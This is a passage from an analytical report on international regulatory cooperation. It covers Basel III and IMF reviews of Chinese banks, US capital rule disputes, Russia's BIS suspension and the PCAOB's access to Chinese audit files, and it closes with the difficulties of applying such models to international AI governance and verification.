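Its most serious criticism was that the CBRC lacked operational independence. The State Council could overturn its decisions, and the law did not require the government to give public reasons for dismissing its chair. The assessors doubted that the CBRC could always put bank safety first when the government wanted growth or social protection. The CBRC also could not set its own staff numbers, which had not grown for a decade while the banks expanded and became more complex.

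The 2025 assessment went further into the banks' finances. IMF staff tested 55 banks, with close to 80% of the sector's assets, against a severe imaginary downturn. In this scenario, economic growth over two years was 8.2 percentage points lower in total than in the main forecast. This is what happened to common equity, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

| | Common equity |
|---|---|
| All 55 banks, actual, 2023 | 10.7 |
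| All 55 banks, after the downturn, 2026 | 8.2 |
| Six large state-owned banks, after the downturn | 9.7 |
| City commercial banks, after the downturn | 5.4 |

China's minimum capital ratio is 5%. In the IMF's test, 12 of the 55 banks fell below it, none of them a large state-owned bank. When the IMF added the buffers to the requirement, 31 banks fell short, including four of the large state-owned ones. Bringing every tested bank back to the minimum would take capital worth 0.7% of GDP, or 2.5% to restore the buffers too. The IMF called these shortfalls manageable. But the test left out many smaller banks, and a rough calculation suggested that far more of them would run short of capital.

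The IMF also concluded that risks to financial stability had risen since 2017. House prices and sales had fallen, and many of the local government companies that had borrowed for construction were struggling to repay. These companies' debts equalled 46% of GDP at the end of 2023, and banks held three quarters of that debt. IMF staff estimated that 39% to 46% of the debt needed restructuring.

This deeper review looked beyond the text of the rules, but such reviews still depend on what the government agrees to show. The authorities gave the IMF confidential data on the banks it tested, but not each bank's exposure to property developers and local government companies, which were the most pressing risks. The IMF also thought the five largest banks' risk-weighted assets looked rather low compared with their total assets. The banks calculate these figures partly with their own models, and the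 IMF received too little data to check them properly.

The latest figures are similar. The IMF's *2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the banking system's total capital ratio at 15.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and its bad-loan ratio at 1.5%. But regulators had extended their leniency on loans to property firms, local government companies, medium-sized businesses and households. This leniency could hide losses or delay their recognition, and the IMF said it should stop. Chinese officials replied that loan classification rules introduced in 2023 had made the quality of banks' assets much more transparent. Banks had until December 2025 to apply these rules fully, so the third-quarter figures could not yet reflect their full effect.

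### What a "compliant" grade is evidence of

China's 2013 grade is good evidence that China had put the Basel minimums into binding rules, with gaps that were minor, judging by the figures the CBRC supplied. Those rules give supervisors a definite requirement to enforce and make a Chinese bank's capital ratio easier to compare with a foreign bank's. But the grade is weak evidence that any particular bank has the capital it reports, and it provides almost no information about lending that has moved off the balance sheet.

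For the largest banks, the IMF's stress test provides some of the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues also found that state banks did not use entrusted lending to escape the rules, which suggests that their compliance was real. These banks are probably fairly safe, but it is less clear how much the Basel rules contributed. The average common equity ratio was about 10% in 2012, not far below the 10.7% at the 55 largest banks in 2023, though the two groups differ. The rules did give banks a reason to keep adding capital as they grew. The state also helped as their owner. In 2025 the finance ministry and state-owned companies put 520 billion yuan into four of the big banks, which raised their capital ratios by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

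Supervision has improved too. The IMF credits China with stricter rules on loan classification and related-party transactions since 2017, and with closer supervision of whole banking groups. It says these changes, like Basel III, helped supervisors concentrate on risk.

The authorities also curbed shadow banking. A 2018 reform tackled the implied guarantees on wealth management and similar products, and the layers of investment that had hidden where savers' money went. Assets under management outside the banks' balance sheets fell from 130% of GDP in 2017 to 95%, and the IMF judged that the risks from non-bank finance had declined. China did this through domestic regulation of a market that the Basel reviewers had left out of their securitisation review.

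## Did the arrangement hold as relations between China and the United States worsened?

When China joined the Basel Committee in 2009, it and the United States were hardly rivals in banking. Their banks did little business across borders, so neither country's banks took many customers from the other's. The two governments were also on better terms than they were later. Washington had started the enlargement that brought China in, and in 2012 it promised to move quickly on Chinese banks' applications to expand in America. Because the 2013 review of China's capital rules took place in this period, it is weak evidence that China would let a rival grade its rules, although it is good evidence that China would let foreigners do so.

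From 2018 the two governments openly treated each other as rivals. The table sets the main events beside what happened to the Basel standards.

| | Relations between the two governments | Basel standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | In July the United States puts tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliates the same day | In the same month China's rules on net stable funding and large exposures take effect |
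| 2019 | The United States restricts exports to Huawei in May and labels China a currency manipulator in August | In November the Committee grades both sets of Chinese rules "compliant" |
| 2020–21 | The United States sanctions Chinese officials over Hong Kong and Xinjiang | The United States finalises its own net stable funding rule |
| 2022 | In October the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Foreign experts review the American net stable funding rule |
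| 2023 | In October the United States tightens the chip controls | In November China publishes its rules for final Basel III |
| 2024 | In May the United States announces a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars | In January China's new rules take effect |
| 2025 | In April American tariffs on Chinese goods reach 145%, before a truce in May | All Committee members, including both countries, call for full implementation of Basel III |

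### What the two timelines show

Neither country left the Committee or refused a review. China's 2019 reviews are the clearest case. A review takes about a year, so the foreign experts must have done nearly all their work on China after the first tariffs. The Committee published China's two top grades on 7 November in *RCAP Argentina and China* (2019), a routine notice that reported the same result for Argentina. The Committee approves such reports by consensus, so the American agencies could have held up China's grades. They did not, although the US Treasury had labelled China a currency manipulator three months earlier.

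Peer review of American rules also continued. Between June 2022 and July 2023, a team led by a Swiss supervisor examined the American rule on net stable funding, and the first chip controls came during its work. An official from Hong Kong's monetary authority helped check the draft report, and the mainland's two agencies belonged to the Committee that approved it. The Basel Committee judged the rule "largely compliant" overall but one of its four parts "materially non-compliant". The main reason was that American banks needed no stable funding for their safest securities, chiefly government bonds, or for some short-term loans backed by them. The Basel text requires stable funding equal to 5% of such securities' value.

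The effect was modest. The eight banks in the sample held $1,624 billion of these securities. Applying 5% to them would add about $81 billion to the banks' required funding and lower their combined ratio from 121% to roughly 119%. The American agencies disputed a minor finding about deposits held in trusts, but they thanked the team and restated their commitment to peer review.

This record has limits as evidence. The two governments were fighting over trade, technology and Hong Kong, and neither was trying to weaken the other's bank rules. The years since 2018 can therefore show whether hostility spreads from other fields into a technical committee, but not whether the committee could survive a conflict over bank rules. China's new rules of 2024 are also weak evidence of cooperation, because China had domestic motives for them. The Committee has published no review of China since 2019, so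 no foreign team has reported on Chinese rules since the chip controls.

The division of labour in Washington may have helped the arrangement hold. Trade officials handle tariffs and the Commerce Department runs export controls, while the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators hold the American seats on the Basel Committee. These regulators can keep working with Chinese supervisors as long as nobody asks them to join the wider dispute. Sanctions affect banking more directly. A law of July 2020 lets the United States penalise foreign banks that do significant business with officials it has sanctioned over Hong Kong, but the law did not change capital standards.

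### An American proposal stricter than Basel

A dispute inside the United States strained the standards more than tension with China did. In July 2023 American regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules, often called the "Basel III endgame", for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regulators were also responding to the failure of three banks of that size earlier that year.

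The American proposal went beyond the Basel minimum in several places. It set a risk weight of 40% for the safest home loans, where Basel has 20%, so at the 8% minimum a $100 loan would have needed $3.20 of capital instead of $1.60. It also left out Basel's lower risk weight for loans to small businesses. According to a comment letter to the Federal Reserve by Zaring (2026), a Wharton professor who studies the Committee, capital requirements would likely have risen by 16% for American banks, 10% for European banks and 3% for British ones. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, said at the time that the proposal "exceeds what is required by the Basel agreement".

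Banks fought the rule hard. Opponents and others sent more than 350 comment letters, and the industry warned that the rule would push lending out of regulated banks, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). In 2024 the Fed outlined a softer version that would have raised capital requirements for American G-SIBs by 9%, but that did not become law either. The fight made "Basel" a term of abuse in American politics, although the Committee had not asked for much of what the banks disliked.

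### The replacement of March 2026

In March 2026 the regulators, now led by President Trump's appointees, replaced the 2023 proposal with one that lowers capital requirements. R Street, a free-market think tank that supports the change, puts the reduction at about 4.8% for the largest banks and nearly 8% for banks with less than $100 billion of assets. The cut for the largest banks amounts to about $60 billion, according to *Nearly two decades after the global financial crisis, a new regulatory era* (Ekberg, 2026). The Fed's board approved the new proposal by six votes to one.

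Michael Barr, who had championed the 2023 version as the Fed's head of supervision, cast the vote against the new one. He called it a material departure from Basel III in the banks' favour and warned of a global race to the bottom. But Zaring thinks it returns the United States to the Basel baseline.

First, the American proposal omits the output floor for banks' own models. Zaring replies that the floor would have little effect because American banks would hardly use their own models any more, and that Basel lets a country leave the models out. This is a fair answer for most lending, but Barr was especially worried about trading.

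The other dispute is about securitisations. Basel's formula has a more lenient setting reserved for simple and transparent securitisations, while the American proposal applies that setting to securitisations in general. This is looser than the Basel text, though Zaring calls it a calibration for American conditions.

Zaring's case is also weaker than he suggests on loans to companies. Both versions give loans to sound companies a 65% risk weight, and he faults the 2023 version for limiting that weight to companies with publicly traded securities. But the 2017 Basel text sets the same limit for countries that don't use credit ratings, so the abandoned 2023 version was closer to Basel on this point. Overall, the replacement seems close to the international standard in most areas and below it in a few.

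The rule is not yet final. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Fed, told Congress that she expected the board to vote on it by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). She gave no new estimate of its effect on capital (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The regulators set no deadline for banks to comply when they published the proposal (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

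### The objection to "outsourcing"

On 9 April 2025, Trump raised his new tariff on Chinese goods to 125%. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the tariffs to the American Bankers Association, as National Mortgage News' *Bessent defends tariffs, calls for deregulation* (2025) reports. He also said the United States should not "outsource" financial regulation to global bodies. *Mr Bessent goes to Basel* treats that remark as the arrival of "America First" at the Committee.

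Both positions put national control first, but the objection to Basel was not aimed at China. It applied as much to rules that Europeans had helped write, and it was made to American bankers who wanted lighter requirements. The administration did not propose to leave, either. Bessent's deputy, Michael Faulkender, credited the Basel accords with "important strides" and said the United States would "insist on some differences" to suit its economy (Kutler 2025, *Will the U.S. Be Cooperative or Confrontational on Basel III?*).

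Bessent also said the Treasury would play a greater role in bank regulation, Lawder and Schroeder of Reuters reported. This could later affect relations with China, because the Treasury administers American financial sanctions and a bigger role for it would weaken the separation that has kept bank supervisors out of the wider conflict.

Part of the case for national tailoring rests on democratic accountability rather than nationalism. The ABA Banking Journal (2023), the American Bankers Association's magazine, complained that the Committee and similar bodies ask for comments only after the substance of a proposal has taken shape. The discussions also usually take place abroad, and their hosts present them as relevant to global banks, so a bank in Kansas may not realise that the result could affect it.

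Other arguments are economic:

- Representative Andy Barr, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on banking, said that American regulators had long made banks hold more capital than other countries' standards require, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).
- Bowman's Federal Reserve (2026) speech on the new proposals said they would reduce the incentive for mortgages and business lending to move outside regulated banks.
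- The R Street Institute argues that no committee can calculate the right amount of capital, and that markets price a bank's risk faster than regulators do.

The accountability argument is weaker than it sounds. A Basel text binds no American bank until American regulators have published a draft and taken comments, and those comments helped to stop the 2023 proposal. Andy Barr complains mainly that the United States went further than Basel required, which was its own choice. R Street's argument would apply to any capital minimum, including a purely American one. R Street also overlooks deposit insurance, which gives most depositors little reason to care how risky their bank is.

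Bowman's point is stronger. Chinese banks responded to a strict limit on loans by moving lending off their balance sheets, and American lending can move too. A country with deep bond and mortgage markets may have good reason to want different weights from one that relies on bank loans. But the Committee's Charter allows members to set stricter rules than the agreed minimum. If every large member also lowers the requirements it finds inconvenient, the agreed standards no longer function as a minimum.

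### Britain and Europe wait for Washington

American delay led other members to delay too. The European Commission has twice postponed its remaining Basel III rules, on market risk, by a year. Zaring notes that each time it cited a lack of clarity about what "other major jurisdictions" would do. In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed the British version by a year, citing uncertainty about American timing.

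Market risk is the risk of losses on the securities and derivatives a bank trades. European and British banks compete directly with American banks in this trading, so their governments had the most to lose by going first.

The Committee's figures also show that this part of the package is the furthest behind. By the end of September 2026, final Basel III was complete in 47% of jurisdictions, but the Basel Committee reports large differences between its parts:

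| Part of final Basel III | Jurisdictions where it is in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 85% |
| Risk that a derivatives counterparty's credit worsens | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | More than 40% |

The overall figure is consistent with nine of 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. It counts small and large markets equally, and the United States, the EU and Britain had not finished implementing the standards. In the previous 12 months, the market-risk rules took effect in only one more jurisdiction. But the Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027. With few exceptions, members have told their banks to apply the standards by April 2027.

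China, by contrast, put its rules into effect in January 2024 without waiting for the United States, whose proposal was six months old and already in trouble. If rivalry between states were the main obstacle to common rules, China should have been the member most reluctant to go first. Instead, the governments that held back were American allies whose banks compete most closely with Wall Street. China's punctuality is less impressive, though, because its banks earn most of their money from lending at home and had little to lose from lighter American rules on trading.

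### The fear of unravelling

Some former officials think the whole standard could collapse. Davies (2025), in *The Basel consensus is cracking*, dismisses the members' joint call for implementation "in full and consistently" as a façade. Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes that supervisors are good at presenting departures from the rules as minor variations. They did this in the past for temporary exceptions, but he doubts it would work for a deliberate move in the opposite direction. He notes that Fed governor Stephen Miran had even questioned the extra capital requirement for global systemically important banks.

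Davies also reports a warning from Klaas Knot, a Dutch central banker who then chaired the FSB. Many countries give foreign banks easier access if they judge the home country's rules to be equivalent to their own. If Basel III unravels, Knot said, those judgements may no longer hold, and American banks would lose the benefit of open markets. This gives the United States a selfish reason to stay close to the standard, which may partly explain why the administration's proposal keeps most of the Basel structure.

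There are signs of loosening elsewhere. Ekberg, who used to work for an association of international banks, notes that the Bank of England announced targeted changes to capital requirements in July 2026, to rebalance them for domestic banks relative to foreign competitors. The EU plans to debate parts of its Basel rules in 2027. But he finds that no other member has made changes nearly as large as the American ones, and British and European officials have warned against deregulation for its own sake. So far the evidence suggests that the package has been delayed and somewhat diluted, but most of it is in force in most places.

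### Russia after 2022

Russia is the extreme case. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions as applicable, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine, the country's central bank, had asked for the suspension, as it explains in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*.

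Because the BIS hosts the Basel Committee, the suspension in effect ended Russia's part in its work, although Russia is still a member in name. The Committee's adoption figures exclude Russia because its entry has not been updated since September 2021. The Committee last published reviews of Russian rules in March 2016, and its timetable for the current round, which runs to 2030, does not include Russia.

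Russia lost its place because of a war and the sanctions that followed, not because of a disagreement over bank capital, and its record of adopting the standards did not protect it. A conflict over Taiwan could lead to similar sanctions on China. Governments would have more reason to hesitate, since China has five G-SIBs and a far larger role in world trade and finance than Russia, but they might well impose sanctions anyway.

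The Committee carried on without Russia, and China remained a member. That suggests the Committee can survive the loss of one modest banking system, but it doesn't show how the standards would fare if one of the two largest left.

### Which has been the larger threat?

As of December 2026, domestic politics has damaged the shared standard more than great-power rivalry has. American regulators, banks and politicians were already fighting over the 2023 proposal under President Biden, well before Bessent's speech. Their dispute delayed the American rules by years and gave Britain and the EU a reason to delay theirs. It is hard to find a Basel rule that China or the United States weakened or postponed because of the other during the same period.

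Rivalry is still a greater threat than domestic politics if it becomes severe enough. Domestic politics has led members to adopt rules late and in looser form, but they still attend meetings and accept reviews, and a later government can tighten the rules again. Sanctions removed Russia from the work within two weeks, and more than four years later it has not returned. China and the United States have stayed well short of that point, and the Committee plans to publish its reviews of their leverage rules in the same quarter of 2027.

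## What happened when foreign oversight reached records China treats as secret?

The Basel reviewers graded public rules. From 2007, American audit regulators asked China for the confidential files behind individual companies' accounts, a more intrusive request. China kept them from completing any inspections on the mainland for 15 years, then gave way within months. Auditing is as technical as bank capital, so the difference in China's response suggests that it resists outside review more when the review involves confidential files.

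### Why American inspectors wanted Chinese files

An auditor checks a company's accounts and tells investors whether they are reliable. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, only firms registered with the PCAOB may audit these companies. The requirement applies wherever the firm is, so a Shanghai audit firm with a client on the New York Stock Exchange has to register and accept inspections.

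PCAOB inspectors review some of a firm's audits without redoing them. They interview the staff and read the working papers, which record the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. These papers generally include ledgers, schedules of transactions, organisation charts and details of who owns the audited company, according to a speech by the SEC's head of international affairs, *Resolving the Lack of Audit Transparency in China and Hong Kong* (Fischer, 2022).

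China objected on grounds of secrecy and of sovereignty over access to records in China. Before 2013, Chinese firms withheld audit papers, saying that handing them over would break Chinese law, according to Shearman & Sterling's *PCAOB Announces Agreement with China* (2013). The authorities also cited national security. On sovereignty, Chinese officials held that the PCAOB could see papers only under a cooperative agreement, and only after the officials had reviewed them, according to *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021). Other governments had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

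Two compromises with China failed. In May 2013 US and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum on exchanging documents for investigations, but it did not allow inspections, FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013) reported. In a note later added to its announcement, the PCAOB (2013) said Chinese cooperation had been insufficient. In 2016 it began a pilot inspection of one firm but could not finish because Chinese authorities withheld or blacked out information it needed. China insisted that cooperation had succeeded in many cases, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. and China Sign Historic Agreement on Audit Firm Supervision*.

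Refusing did China very little harm in these years. Its audit firms kept breaking American law, but their clients kept their listings, and American investors put more and more money into those companies.

### The countdown to delisting

Congress changed this with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting audit firms completely.
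2. The SEC names the companies that use those firms.
3. If the SEC names a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in the company's shares on American markets.

Once the PCAOB had made its finding, the countdown needed no further decision by politicians, who might have traded it away in other negotiations.

On 5 December 2021 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) said it had made "positive progress" in talks with US regulators, according to CnEVPost's *Chinese securities regulator says it recently had constructive communication with US SEC* (2021). Eleven days later the PCAOB (2021) found that Chinese authorities were preventing complete inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. Fifteen firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. That figure includes shares traded outside New York, so it overstates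 the value of the shares at risk there.

The SEC had conclusively named 40 companies by 20 May 2022 and more than 170 by December. The first bans could have come in 2024, or in 2023 if Congress shortened the countdown, which it was already considering.

China's position began to change in the spring of 2022. In March, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, opened investigations into two mainland firms and one in Hong Kong. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, started helping with the PCAOB's requests for documents in April, four months before the two sides reached an agreement. That month China also released a draft revision of its confidentiality rules for companies listing abroad for comment, according to Winston & Strawn (2022).

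### Two accounts of one agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet: China Agreement* (2022), the agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, keep what it needed from them, and interview everyone involved in an audit.

The CSRC described the same agreement as reciprocal. According to a Xinhua report carried by Xinmin Evening News (2022), either side may inspect audit firms in the other's territory, and the side receiving a request must help as far as the law allows. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022) reported that the two accounts did not quite match. The agreement's text is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether "as far as the law allows" gave China a way to refuse.

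The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting it. From September to November 2022, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, chosen from the types that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. The inspectors requested documents in two batches, partly to see whether China would deliver, and both arrived on time. The inspections continued after the United States imposed its first controls on advanced chips partway through.

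The PCAOB withdrew its finding on 15 December 2022, nearly a year after making it, and the SEC stopped naming companies. Later that month, Congress changed the law so that any new refusal would lead to a ban after two years instead of three.

The PCAOB's first inspection reports on the two firms, published on 10 May 2023, describe serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but the company's accounts may still be accurate. The PCAOB had picked the audits partly for their risk, and it had said in December that the early results resembled those of other first inspections around the world. But nobody could have found these weaknesses by reading China's auditing rules.

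The arrangement has lasted four years, with some strain. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, as Roland reports in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made his first visit to the mainland and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He also met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to keep the agreement going while Washington increases its scrutiny. The PCAOB has to reconsider its position at least once a year, and its page on *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no finding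 in effect against any country.

### What changed China's position?

The threat of exclusion fits the timing best. More than a decade of talks, memorandums and pilots had not produced one complete inspection on the mainland. The PCAOB announced complete access a year after it started the countdown. Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

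Chinese statements also point to the threat of delisting, so the evidence doesn't come only from American officials, who had reasons to credit an American law. The CSRC said it hoped the agreement would let companies avoid delisting, and the Xinhua report stressed keeping the route to overseas listings open. Passing the law was not enough, though. China was still blocking inspections a year later and moved only when companies were about to appear on a list.

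The inspection procedures probably made it easier for China to give way. The CSRC handled the PCAOB's document requests and arranged for witnesses to appear, and the first inspectors worked in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. Lawyers expected inspectors to be able to view restricted data, such as personal information, but not copy it, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. Chinese officials could truthfully say that they were cooperating under an agreement that bound both sides. The United States gave up little by promising reciprocity, because American companies rarely list in mainland China.

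Such procedures can't explain the change by themselves, because the 2013 memorandum was also reciprocal and gave Chinese authorities a role, and it did not work. No one outside the two governments can compare its terms in detail with those of the 2022 agreement, which is secret.

The evidence is weaker that China won limits on which companies' papers the Americans could see. The PCAOB reports no exempt companies, and it sought out the sensitive ones. But in May 2022 Fischer suggested that Chinese authorities could protect secrets by withdrawing companies they considered "too sensitive to comply" from American exchanges, then open the files of the rest. On 12 August, two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, such as low trading volumes, so it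 is only a plausible guess that they left to protect secrets.

The other way is to keep secrets out of the audit file. Davis Polk notes that the CSRC made listed companies mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information. If a company keeps its secrets out of the file, an inspector can receive a complete, unredacted copy without seeing them.

### Reading rules and reading records

The Basel Committee's peer reviews, under RCAP, differ from these inspections in almost every respect:

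| | RCAP | PCAOB inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Published rules, plus bank data that the Chinese regulator gathers | Confidential files on individual companies |
| Reviewers | Experts from several countries, reporting to a Committee on which China sits | One American body |
| Choice of what to examine | Set largely by the Basel text | The PCAOB's alone |
| Who else faces review | Every member, including the United States | American firms in principle, though China has little occasion to inspect them |
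| If the results are poor | A lower published grade | Time to correct the problem, then publicity or penalties for the audit firm |
| If the country refuses access | No formal penalty | A trading ban on the companies concerned |

The last two rows show different problems. Chinese companies faced exclusion because their government would not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors' work, not because that work was bad. Once inspectors got in, poor results mostly led to the same remedies the PCAOB uses everywhere. For example, a firm has a year to fix weaknesses in its quality control, and the PCAOB publishes them if it doesn't.

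The cases differ in too many ways to prove that China objected because the records were confidential. It might have objected to inspection by a single foreign body, or by an American one. Two episodes from banking help a little. China belongs to the IMF, which had no sanction to threaten, yet it withheld some data on individual banks from the IMF's 2025 assessment. The Federal Reserve alone judged Chinese bank supervision before approving ICBC's American purchase, and China wanted that judgement. So the kind of record seems to matter more than who asks for it, although these are only two cases.

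### Was secrecy the real obstacle?

Chinese officials may have believed that the working papers could damage national security, and opened them only once they had adequate protections. Or they may have mainly wanted to keep a foreign regulator out, and used secrecy as a bargaining position because it was a respectable reason to give.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from the CSRC, which said when it announced the agreement that audit working papers "generally do not contain state secrets" or other sensitive information. Fischer had argued much the same three months earlier, noting that more than 50 other jurisdictions allowed the PCAOB full inspections. The CSRC also began handing over documents while the revised confidentiality rules were still a draft. And it is hard to see why the government would have released the files of state-owned companies unredacted to keep some companies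 on a foreign exchange if those files had been truly dangerous.

The concern could still have been sincere. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and a file can be awkward for a government without containing a state secret, for example if it reveals who really owns a company. China also took the trouble to obtain some protection for restricted data. Its long refusal is weak evidence either way, because refusing had few consequences before 2020, and a government only slightly worried about the papers would have refused just as a gravely worried one would.

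The episode shows that when China had to choose, it valued its companies' access to American investors more than keeping most of these files closed. For most companies, then, secrecy looks more like a position China could give up than a firm requirement. It may have been a firm requirement for a few, and those companies could leave American exchanges.

China accepted a grade on its published rules without any threat, but it resisted letting a foreign regulator choose among confidential records and act on what it found. It gave way when refusal carried a definite penalty and a deadline, and when the procedure let it present the result as cooperation. The pressure worked because the United States controlled something Chinese companies wanted and could credibly withhold it, and because China could tolerate showing most of the files. Where records matter more to national security, as an AI developer's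 might, the same threat could lead a government to pull its companies out of the foreign market and keep the files closed.

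## Why might AI be a harder case than bank capital?

Several proposals for governing AI draw on financial bodies, though not always the Basel Committee. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an organisation that would set safety standards for AI, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Their model from finance is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and monitors whether countries' rules meet them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also draw on the FATF, along with the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, and other countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries.

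Pablo Hernández de Cos made the most direct appeal to bank regulation. In January 2024, while he chaired the Basel Committee, he urged leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for dealing with AI, the Financial Times (2024) reported. He cited "really remarkable" cooperation in finance through a pandemic and two wars. That April, *Managing AI in banking* (Hernández de Cos, 2024) covered a narrower subject, the AI that banks themselves use.

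Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes a chapter on Basel and other financial bodies, which it uses to illustrate useful functions, such as watching for new threats to stability, without picking one body to copy. Later work also draws on a range of models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists financial standard-setters among many precedents that scholars use, and suggests that AI may end up with several overlapping institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on aviation and shipping, which combine common standards with continuous oversight. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would develop tests for advanced models and work with American federal agencies. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* likens it to FINRA, the American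 securities industry's self-regulatory body.

The argument that Basel's record will not carry over to AI has four premises:

1. Basel reviewers read published rules, while AI reviewers would have to examine models, data centres and perhaps military systems.
2. A rival's safer banks cost a state little, while a rival's lead in AI may threaten it.
3. Foreign markets rewarded China for complying with bank standards.
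4. Supervisors can express a bank's capital as a ratio, while nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

### Published rules and hidden systems

An RCAP reviewer can do much of the assessment by reading a translation of a country's banking rules. Suppose an AI standard required developers to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A reviewer could easily confirm that a country had such a rule, but checking whether a developer had obeyed it would mean seeing the test results and perhaps repeating the tests on the model. The reviewer would also need to know that the developer wasn't running an untested model in another data centre.

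Inspecting an AI model could give someone a chance to steal it, a risk that reading bank rules does not carry. A trained model is stored as a large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring body to obtain leading developers' technology. Ho and colleagues add that states may fear inspections would reveal their secrets to adversaries. China resisted opening even ordinary companies' audit files until those companies were close to losing their American listings.

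Ho and colleagues describe several ways to monitor whether countries comply. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more intrusive option is to check countries' regulations and, in some cases, how well countries enforce them. A still more intrusive option is to have inspectors look for large data centres and enter them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. The Basel Committee has relied on self-reports and reviews of rules, so its record is little evidence of whether rivals would accept inspectors.

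AI regulators may also find it harder to know whom to inspect. China's Capital Rules covered 511 commercial banks, all known to the regulator. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition told Verdict that hundreds of thousands of language models were already running on personal computers. This matters less for the most advanced models. Training them takes so much computing power that Ho and colleagues think large projects may be easier to track.

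Exempting military AI would leave a bigger gap than China left when it exempted its policy banks from its bank rules, because the exemption would cover the systems that a rival fears most. Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expect the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most advanced development takes place, and they expect arms control to be slower. But an army can use the same general-purpose model as a bank, and a government could put a project under military control to keep reviewers out.

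The best objection is that reviewers could start with the written rules. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, each country's regulators oversee its own AI companies, so no foreign reviewer has to enter a laboratory. Reviewers could ask whether the law requires safety tests, who sees the results and whether anyone can stop a dangerous release. None of this would reveal how a model works. China's 2013 review shows that this kind of review can lead to changes, since the CBRC fixed about 90 gaps in its rules without showing foreigners any loan files.

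This objection shows that rivals could review each other to some extent, but not that the reviews would reassure them. Good rules did not stop Baoshang Bank's owner from emptying it of funds, and the Chinese public paid for most of the damage. If a state had equally good rules but hid an AI project, the harm might fall on its rival.

Ho and colleagues suggest that automated tools, perhaps using AI, could inspect large training runs without revealing secrets. Developers are also experimenting with outside access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. A foreign government could in principle rely on such evaluators' reports, as the Basel reviewers relied on data from the CBRC, but it would have to trust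 evaluators working inside a rival's companies. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and note that states have often failed to agree on verification, as with biological weapons.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

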